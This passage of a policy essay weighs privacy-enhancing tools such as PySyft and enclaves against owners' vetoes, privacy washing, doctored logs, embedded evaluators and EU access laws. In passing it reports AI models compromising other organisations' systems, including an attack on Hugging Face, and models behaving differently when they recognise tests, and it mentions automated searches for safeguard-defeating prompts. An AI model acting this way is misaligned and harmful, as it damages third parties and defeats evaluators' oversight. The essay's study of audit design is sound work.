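Even if PETs worked perfectly and cost nothing, OpenMined's argument would still depend on its second premise, that owners refuse access because sharing would expose private assets. The owner would also have to agree to any audit.

### The owner's veto

In PySyft's basic workflow, the data owner controls an audit in several ways. It chooses which data to load, so an evaluator cannot ask about anything else. It reads each program and may reject it. It also sets the privacy budget, so it can approve a question but make the answer too noisy to be useful.

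Beers and Toner concede that owners could veto any research question in the deployments up to early 2025, and that many owners may be less willing than those in the pilots. With a veto, an owner could approve ten harmless questions, reject the one that matters, and truthfully announce that outsiders had audited it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

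Control over access can also influence what evaluators write. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, because the standard cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, and PETs do not remove that incentive.

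Privacy-enhancing technologies do make some refusals of access harder to defend. If a short program returns only two percentages from a large log, the log's owner cannot plausibly say that running it would expose users' chats. But this puts pressure on the owner only if other people hear about the refusal. The research group Transluce negotiated a useful term for its work inside OpenAI. It will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. PySyft's users could adopt the same rule.

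An enclave can also weaken the developer's veto. In the 2026 pilot, Google could decline the whole test but could not reject individual prompts, because it could not read them. The gatekeeping objection is therefore strongest against the basic workflow, in which the owner reads everything.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives a formal account of why both sides need secrecy. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs from the evaluator. The two sides have a *mutual privacy problem* when the overlaps P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. In a PySyft audit, the owner's chat log may belong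 to the first overlap and the evaluator's code to the second, because the owner wants to read the code before running it.

An owner that reads the evaluator's code learns what the evaluator suspects, and can then prepare a rebuttal, train the model to do well on that measure, or refuse. Bucknall and colleagues argue that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to trust either their independence or their results. But an owner that cannot read the code has to worry about what it might reveal. The 2026 pilot's team designed a list of approved functions for an owner's hidden code. Extending that list to the evaluator's code could partly solve this problem, but the owner would still need a limit on what the answer could reveal, such as differential privacy.

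### Other reasons to refuse

Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners have good reasons for secrecy, including the cost of training a model. They also identify motives for secrecy that PETs don't address. A company might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims or to conceal that it mishandled personal data. PETs could make such a company more reluctant to allow scrutiny, because a reliable answer would hurt it in court. A company may also fear embarrassment, since a finding that its feed promotes extremism would damage it even if the finding revealed nothing about any user.

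These are claims about incentives, and Bucknall and colleagues do not document companies refusing audits for these reasons. The pilots cannot settle the question because the companies volunteered. A direct test of OpenMined's premise would offer PETs to owners who had already refused an audit and count how many then agreed. Without such a test, the premise is plausible for some owners but doubtful as a general account of why companies refuse audits.

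### Privacy washing

Some researchers make the broader criticism that companies use PETs to make harmful uses of data look respectful of privacy. They call this *privacy washing*. *PETs and AI* (De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues) reports on a March 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where academics, regulators and people from industry discussed the problem. *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) develops the criticism through two products. Shrishak helped organise the seminar and co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not independent of each other.

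One product was Apple's planned system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which would have computed an identifier for each photo on a user's phone and compared it with identifiers of known images. Murphy and Shrishak accept that the system met Apple's definition of privacy, but object that a government could have abused it to target political opponents. Apple dropped the plan. The other product was Google's Topics, which chose advertisements using interests that the Chrome browser inferred from a person's browsing. It relied less on tracking cookies but still predicted people's behaviour so that advertisers could target them. Google has also retired it.

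Much of this criticism does not apply to audits. Apple and Google proposed new ways to process their users' data, whereas an audit is supposed to tell outsiders about the company. The criticism does apply when an audit combines records that nobody had combined before, as in OpenMined's example of a streaming service and a hospital. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) describes how Google and Mastercard used secure multi-party computation to combine user data. It also describes a better use in Boston, where institutions pooled wage data to measure pay gaps, and everyone knew in advance which data the researchers would use and what they would compute.

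Murphy and Shrishak observe that only a few large companies control the infrastructure that modern PETs need. Google, which was both host and subject of the 2026 test, is a clear example. Members of a Dagstuhl panel also warned that transparency can become another form of privacy washing unless someone enforces and verifies it. A company could protect every user's record during an audit while limiting the audit to an easy question.

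### Altered logs and substituted models

An enclave can run a computation correctly on the wrong data or model. Beers and Toner list deleted logs and swapped models among the tricks that "future setups" could prevent. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a developer might be tempted to swap models because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that customers find most useful. They suggest giving each version a public identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An enclave could check the weights it loads against this identifier, but the developer would still need to show that its public service, which may run on thousands of machines, uses the same weights.

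Logs are harder to check because a company that sees the question first could delete rows and sign what is left. A regulator could reduce this risk by making companies sign each day's log as they create it, so that later deletions are detectable. To look for events that the company never recorded, researchers could run test accounts and check whether their activity appears in the log.

### How deep an audit must go

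NTIA reported in 2024 that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need access only to a model's inputs and outputs, but that someone studying how much harm the model could do if misused may need much more. One commenter suggested copying the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

Evaluators who can only prompt a model are also limited in how well they can test it. Bucknall and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Casper and others, say that access to the model's internals allows more powerful methods, such as using information about how small changes affect the output to search automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Access to training data helps evaluators interpret their results. For example, GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, looks less impressive to someone who knows that the model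 may have trained on many similar drawings.

PySyft could help with these questions, since an owner can load weights or training data and run approved code on them. But it cannot replace a conversation with an engineer, and it is poorly suited to finding problems that outsiders don't suspect. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and that outsiders had no way to discover or verify this themselves. A PySyft account would not have helped outsiders discover it, because they would not have known what to ask.

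Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A model might cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and the danger may depend on how staff monitor it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) says a primary way to detect this is to read the model's written reasoning, which owners can choose not to share. Apollo was seeking embedded work when it argued for embedded evaluators, but the limits it describes are real, and hiding the prompts does not remove them.

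More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They asked companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, shield them from retaliation, and limit redactions to a few protected interests. The signatories include Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, one of the evaluators in Google's enclave test. He signed in a personal capacity, but his signature suggests that even someone close to the test sees a need for deeper access. The letter makes an exception for customers' sensitive data, and PETs could help there by letting evaluators ask questions about that data without reading it.

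Evaluators who work inside a company remain under its control, as OpenAI's first embedded assessments show. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, some internal evaluations and many transcripts, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

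Apollo's team of six has four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These evaluators will see things that no enclave test would show them, but OpenAI still decides how much they can see.

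More access does not guarantee a useful finding, a distinction made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, a problem that neither an enclave nor a desk at OpenAI would solve. An enclave can prove that a test ran as agreed, but people still have to decide whether the test measured anything important.

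### Laws that compel access

Beers and Toner propose addressing the veto through legislation that would give researchers a safe harbour and require owners to cooperate. Researchers need both measures. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which draws on a review of seven AI companies' policies, explains that outsiders need accounts to test these systems and that companies can restrict those accounts. A safe harbour would protect a researcher testing a public chatbot, but it would not require the company to run her code on private logs. The proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a duty of that kind, but only for social media companies.

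Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to give vetted researchers access to data. A researcher who wants private data applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which vets the researcher and sends the platform a request. The platform may ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the coordinator decides whether to change the request.

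This procedure makes OpenMined's argument stronger than it is in a voluntary system. A platform that cites trade secrets would have a weak case if the researcher could run her program without seeing the log. PySyft, or a similar tool, could be the alternative the platform has to propose.

In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) describes the legal duty as helpful but imperfect. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the act never defines "data" and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. PETs could make this worse if platforms used them to argue that researchers never need individual records. However, Zaccour and colleagues, who simulated audits, recommend noisy totals as a supplement to such records.

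The act has also begun to affect AI companies. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly designated services have four months to comply, so ChatGPT has until December. According to Bruns, the Commission used the search category because the act has none for AI platforms. It is therefore unclear how much of the chatbot's other activity researchers will be able to study. The duty concerns systemic risks to the EU and may not give researchers access to a model's weights.

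Shared approval between a company and a regulator works only if the law settles what happens when they disagree. In the 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK institute each had to approve the code, so either could stop the test. A regulator that joined on those terms would gain a veto, but the company would keep its own. The regulator needs the legal power to order the company to approve a study if the company refuses.

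### One question, four arrangements

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform's feed amplifies extremist videos. She plans to compare the next 100 recommendations shown to users who watched one such video with those shown to similar users who did not. The company objects that the log of recommendations is private and that her list of extremist videos is unfair. It also fears a lawsuit, though it may not say so.

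An interface run by the company that owns a video feed might give a researcher each video's title and total views, but not which users received which recommendations. The company would not have to refuse her, because the interface offers no way to request that data. She could create test accounts, but these would show only what the feed recommends to invented users, and the company might suspend the accounts.

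PySyft lets a researcher write the comparison herself, test it on mock data, and request two percentages. The company no longer has a good privacy objection, but as the data's owner it can still veto the study because of her list or because it fears a lawsuit. If it approves the study, an enclave can attest that her code ran on the log the company supplied, but she cannot tell whether the company removed the worst videos first.

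If a regulator has the power to approve studies run through PySyft, disputes are decided by someone who does not stand to lose from the results. The company may be right about the list, and the regulator could ask the researcher to repeat the analysis with a second one. Once the regulator approves the study, the company must run it or face a penalty. The regulator can also set a workable privacy budget and require signed daily logs.

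**On-site inspection** lets inspectors trace the log back to the systems that produced it. They can ask engineers how the feed ranks videos and may learn that the company has already studied the question. They also see far more about users, and the public has to trust the inspectors' account. If the company invited them, it can limit what they see, as OpenAI does with its assessors.

| Arrangement | Who can block the study | Who sees what | What outsiders can verify |
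|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-run interface | The company | The researcher sees the fields on offer; the company sees her requests | Little, beyond comparison with test accounts |
| PySyft, owner's veto | The company | The researcher sees mock data and the result; the company sees her code and usually the result | With an enclave, that the agreed code ran on the supplied log |
| PySyft, regulator can approve | The regulator, or a court on appeal | As above, and the regulator sees the code and any objections | Also whether the log changed after signing, if the regulator requires daily signatures |
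| On-site inspection | The company if inspectors come by invitation; otherwise the regulator or a court | Inspectors may see raw records, internal documents and staff; the public sees their report | Inspectors can check the log against its source; the public relies on them |

For this study, PySyft with a regulator's power to approve is the best of the four options, because the question has a statistical answer that the researcher can get without reading anyone's viewing history. If the regulator suspects that the company doctored the log, or if the researcher wants to know why the feed favours these videos, someone will have to examine the company's systems from the inside.
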